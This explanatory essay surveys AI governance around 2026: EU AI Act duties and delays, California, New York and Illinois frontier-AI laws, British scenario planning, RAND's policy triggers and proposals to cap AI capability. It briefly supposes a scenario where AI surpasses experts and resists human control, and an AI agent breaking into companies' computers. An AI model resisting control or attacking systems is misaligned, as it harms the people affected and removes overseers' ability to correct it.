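| AI in products that already need safety checks | Medical devices, lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

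The rules for high-risk uses fit the older idea of specialist AI. A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants has to check the program's training data, keep records, make sure a person can oversee the results and show that the program is accurate enough for the job. The company can do this because it knows what the program is for.

The maker of a general-purpose model does not know how it will be used, so its duties concern the model itself. It must document how the model works and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The company must then test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report major incidents and protect the model from theft. These rules do not depend on when general AI will arrive. Lawmakers used computation as a rough substitute for ability, and they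 can change the threshold.

Many products now fall under both sets of rules. If a recruitment agency uses an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants, the chatbot's maker still has its duties for the model, but the agency has turned a general-purpose product into a high-risk one. The law can then treat the agency as the provider of a hiring system, and a small agency may not know that it has taken on a provider's duties.

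The amendment also delayed the older part of the plan by 16 months, so people turned down by a hiring program must wait until December 2027 for its safeguards. Oddly, the rules for the newer technology came first, in 2025. The Commission argued that companies could not comply before the detailed technical standards were ready. That is a real difficulty, but the delay leaves people without the new safeguards for longer, although they can still use the laws on discrimination and data protection. Dozens of organisations, including Panoptykon and La Quadrature du Net, signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which called on the EU to safeguard the Act.

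### State laws on the largest developers

Three US states have passed similar laws for companies that build the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. The law also protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

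New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires published frameworks, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The shorter deadline matters if an AI agent is breaking into other companies' computers, because with a 15-day deadline most of the damage could happen before the state hears of it.

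Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 the largest developers will need an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that no state had required this before. California and New York make a company's promises public, but Illinois will also have an outside auditor's opinion on whether the company kept them.

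All three laws address dangers that most people would have called long-term ten years ago, and they left the laws on present harms in place. Since January 2026, a different Illinois law has barred employers from using AI that discriminates against applicants or staff. A state can therefore regulate for both horizons at once, though legislators have to find time for two bills.

### Planning without a date

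Laws that apply only to AI systems above a certain size or ability don't require a forecast. It is harder to do without one when deciding how many doctors to train or how much to spend on retraining. The British government handles this by writing several scenarios and testing each plan against all of them.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has published two sets of AI scenarios for 2030. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) began as background for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and drew on more than 70 experts. It is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced it in June 2026. Each set describes five versions of 2030 and leaves out anything the British government might do, so that officials can test their own policies.

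| First edition | Closest match in 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI improves slowly but still gets substantially better |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Slower progress, with more benefit from freely available models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | General-purpose systems replace the "capable narrow AI" |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, and Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | One scenario in which AI surpasses experts and resists control |
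| None | Augmented Growth | An economic boom in which people keep control of most tasks |

The third row matters most for the old split between specialist and general AI. In the first edition, mass automation came from specialist systems that technology firms sold to other businesses. Two and a half years later, GO-Science expected it to come from AI that could do most of a remote worker's tasks. The office defines general AI as AI that performs at human level or better on most cognitive tasks, and by that definition three of its five scenarios for 2030 include it. This does not mean a 60 per cent chance, because GO-Science gives no probabilities.

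The slow scenarios may already underestimate AI's ability to make scientific breakthroughs. At the lowest level of ability that GO-Science considered plausible for 2030, AI supports scientific discovery but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". Less than three months after publication, OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem. GO-Science did expect AI to beat experts in fields where people can check the answers, and mathematics is one of these. The scenario could still be right about medicine or business strategy. Even so, planners who use it as their minimum estimate of AI's abilities should probably raise that estimate.

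In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), written for the OECD, Hobbs and colleagues describe four simpler scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The main possibility GO-Science leaves out is a complete stall. A stall now looks the least likely of the four, but considering it helps identify plans that depend on improvements nobody has made yet.

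Suppose a minister stress-tests a plan to retrain displaced office workers as programmers against two scenarios. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches the level of a recession and AI writes all code. In Slow Burn, few people lose their jobs, but AI still writes nearly all code. The plan fails in both, so the minister can drop it without knowing which is more likely. Training for work that needs physical presence or manual skill would do better, because new jobs appear in that kind of work even in Transformation Economy, though only half the displaced workers find one.

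The method's usefulness depends on which scenarios are chosen. When Britain's health department adapted the 2026 set, it assumed that advanced AI would arrive and used only the three faster scenarios. Its officials reasoned that the health service would have to decide how to use such systems whenever they arrived. That makes sense for finding the greatest strains on the service, but it can't reveal a plan that would fail if AI falls short of expectations. A hospital that trained fewer radiologists after Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice, for example, would have needed to test its plan against a slower scenario.

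### Which policies depend on the date

A forecast alone is of limited use to officials because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, they cannot tell from a 20 per cent chance of some event whether a particular policy would change it. The researchers therefore sorted policies by how much each depends on the date. Unusually, three language models drafted most of the text under the direction of RAND's researchers, who checked and revised it.

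| Policy | What should prompt it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities, and security rules | A demonstrated ability, before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists |
| Research funding, training and computing infrastructure | Nothing, they should continue steadily | They take years to pay off, and stopping and starting is costly |
| Help for displaced workers | Measured effects on jobs, wages and productivity | Governments can adjust the help to the size of the problem |
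| Strict safety requirements in the next few years | A belief that general AI is near | They make sense only if that belief is right |

A government would want expertise, good tests and ways to track progress whether general AI came in 2030 or 2050, or from a different kind of technology, so they belong in none of these rows.

The advice on workers is hard to follow, as Sarma and colleagues recognise, because governments need years to pass laws on unemployment insurance and set up retraining. They have to build the system before they see the job losses, even if they spend most of the money afterwards. If employers use AI to avoid hiring, as some suspect they are doing with American office jobs, few people will lose a job and claim benefits, so governments have to track hiring as well as layoffs.

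### One trigger worked through

Sarma and colleagues gave two examples of advances, either of which should lead government planners who had assumed a late date to revise their assumptions. One is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. The other is AI that automates more than half of AI research.

The "several weeks" in the software trigger must first be given a number, here 80 hours, or two working weeks for one person. According to GO-Science, METR's task length at 50 per cent success rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This 180-fold increase amounts to about seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or one about every three months.

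Going from 12 hours to 80 takes another 2.7 doublings. At the same pace, that would take a little over eight months, so AI would have reached the trigger around October 2026. But that date assumes a 50 per cent success rate, which is too low for a software engineer. At 80 per cent success, METR's figure in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes, which is 4.7 doublings short of 80 hours. If that figure also doubles every three months, AI would reach the trigger around July 2027, about nine months later than at 50 per cent.

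These are projections, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real projects. GO-Science also cites an Epoch AI experiment in which models completed some coding tasks that would take people weeks. Officials could interpret "some" as meeting the trigger or not, depending on whether they wanted to act, so it is much better to set the required success rate and the set of tasks before the result comes in.

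If the government accepts that AI has passed the mark, the trigger should start a review of every policy that assumed a late date, without bringing any new law into force. Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires" because people disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives and because the right response depends on circumstances. AI has already passed professional exams and many hard tests without causing a dramatic change in policy.

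In this example, the review might begin with a labour ministry that had planned to wait for job losses before drafting a retraining law. If AI can finish two-week projects, companies may soon be able to replace whole teams. A law that takes three years to pass would then come too late, so the ministry should start drafting it now. A security agency would ask whether the same models could carry out a two-week cyberattack, and whether it has permission to test them before release. The research budget would stay the same because it never depended on the date.

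The weakness of this approach is that a review can end with a decision to do nothing. An automatic rule is harder to ignore, but a flawed test could trigger an expensive measure. A reasonable compromise would be to require a review with a deadline and a published answer, but leave the choice of measures open.

The research trigger is harder to use because the companies hold the data and because "half" is ambiguous. If AI does 60 of a laboratory's 100 kinds of task, but those 60 took up only 30 per cent of the researchers' time, it has automated more than half of the research by number of tasks but less than a third by time. Sarma and colleagues want companies to agree on a standard measure, but concede that no company will be keen to go first.

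### Choosing specialist AI on purpose

Some people think governments should decide whether general AI is built at all, though forecasters usually assume it will be and ask only when. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, made this case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argued that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. Companies could keep building what he called tools, meaning AI with one or two of these properties, without building systems that have all three.

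AlphaFold would be a tool because it is highly capable at only one task and does not act on its own. A driverless taxi would also be a tool because it is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre proposed legal limits on computing power, including a maximum of 10^27 operations to train a model, and much stricter liability for companies whose systems combined high capability, autonomy and generality. His training limit is 100 times the European threshold for systemic risk, but it would ban larger training runs, which the European threshold does not.

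In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute also published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. It was less restrictive than Aguirre's proposal because it would have let companies build human-level general AI.

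The best argument for these plans is that people could have many of AI's benefits without the greatest danger. The plans also don't rely on a forecast, because a ban on superintelligence sacrifices almost nothing if nobody could have built it before 2060 and matters a great deal if somebody could build it in 2028.

One objection is that tools are much harder to separate from general systems than they look. Drexler's collection of specialist services could do most human work without any one service being general. A company could also give a passive chatbot the autonomy it lacks by connecting it to a simple program that acts on its answers. A law would have to cover combinations of products, which is difficult when different companies make the parts.

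Holding back was also easier to imagine in early 2025. The agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem arguably already combine the three properties that Aguirre wanted to keep apart, so governments would now have to take something away from companies and their customers. A limit on computing power would become less effective as researchers learned to do more with the same amount, and a country that ignored it could gain an advantage. Supporters answer that advanced chips come from very few factories, so governments could track them. Tracking might work for a while if the United States and China both wanted it to.

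The statement's conditions are also vague. Researchers have not agreed on what general AI is, and it is unclear how many of them would have to call superintelligence safe. Opponents can reasonably describe the statement as a permanent ban, though supporters may think that is right if nobody can show the technology is safe.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits on ability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a third course. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each increase. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

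Altman and Brockman's reason goes beyond the usual worry about machines with bad aims. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. But they also think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, so their plan would slow the approach to superintelligence, whereas the 2025 statement would stop it.

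Any such agreement needs a measure. A week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p₁ to the first word that actually comes next, p₂ to the second and so on for N words, its perplexity is

(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N).

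A model that always gave the right word a 10 per cent chance would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. One that gave it a 50 per cent chance would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that companies can calculate for any model on the same text, and it tends to fall steadily as models become more capable.

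Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to cooperate and published his company's figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies also improve their models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can make a model far better at mathematics or programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Under a perplexity limit, they would do more of that. No perplexity score corresponds to general human ability either, because language models have predicted text better than people for years, including when they were worse at nearly everything else.

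Others doubt the motives of AI leaders who warn about the pace of progress. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, remarks on the irony of such a warning from someone who could slow AI down. A shared limit on the pace of development could also protect the leading companies by making it harder for rivals to overtake them. But a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful one, which is a good reason to want an agreement.

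Anthropic took some steps alone on the same day. Landymore reports that its head, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new leading model to help build later ones. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every three months, six weeks is about half the time one doubling takes. These delays are small, but they have already started, while OpenAI's proposal has no agreed measure or limit and nobody to enforce it.

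### Preparing too early and too late

People who want governments to act now often argue that preparing too late for general AI would be worse than preparing too early. If it arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments would have to write rules during a crisis. A government that starts preparing in the 2020s for general AI that arrives in 2050 will only have trained experts and built tests sooner than necessary, and it can use both on the AI that exists in the meantime.

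People who expect general AI at very different times can support the same measure if the possible loss is many times the cost. Suppose that preparing costs $1 billion and prevents a loss only if general AI arrives within ten years. The chance of that is about 16 per cent on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel figures, so preparing is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss of more than about $6 billion. The chance was about 76 per cent on Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which lowers that threshold to about $1.3 billion.

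Sarma and colleagues also give the case against. The money could have gone to present problems, and bad rules can keep useful defensive tools off the market, discourage people from sharing open models and stop research that nobody will ever know about. Officials may give these harms too little weight because they are harder to see than a disaster. The calculation above could also be criticized as Pascal's mugging, because a large enough imagined loss would justify almost any expense.

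Rules can also strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain. If an annual audit cost $2 million, it would use 0.4 per cent of a developer's $500 million revenue but 40 per cent of a start-up's $5 million. State legislators dealt with this by applying their strictest duties only to large developers. However, a small company could one day build a very dangerous model without being subject to those duties.

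It makes sense to require stronger evidence that the danger is close before adopting measures that are hard to undo. Legislators can repeal a duty to report incidents with little loss to the companies, but a ceiling on computing power is harder to reverse if researchers and investors have already moved abroad. Waiting can also be hard to undo. A government with nobody able to test a dangerous model will not be able to find and train testers in the six weeks of Anthropic's delay.
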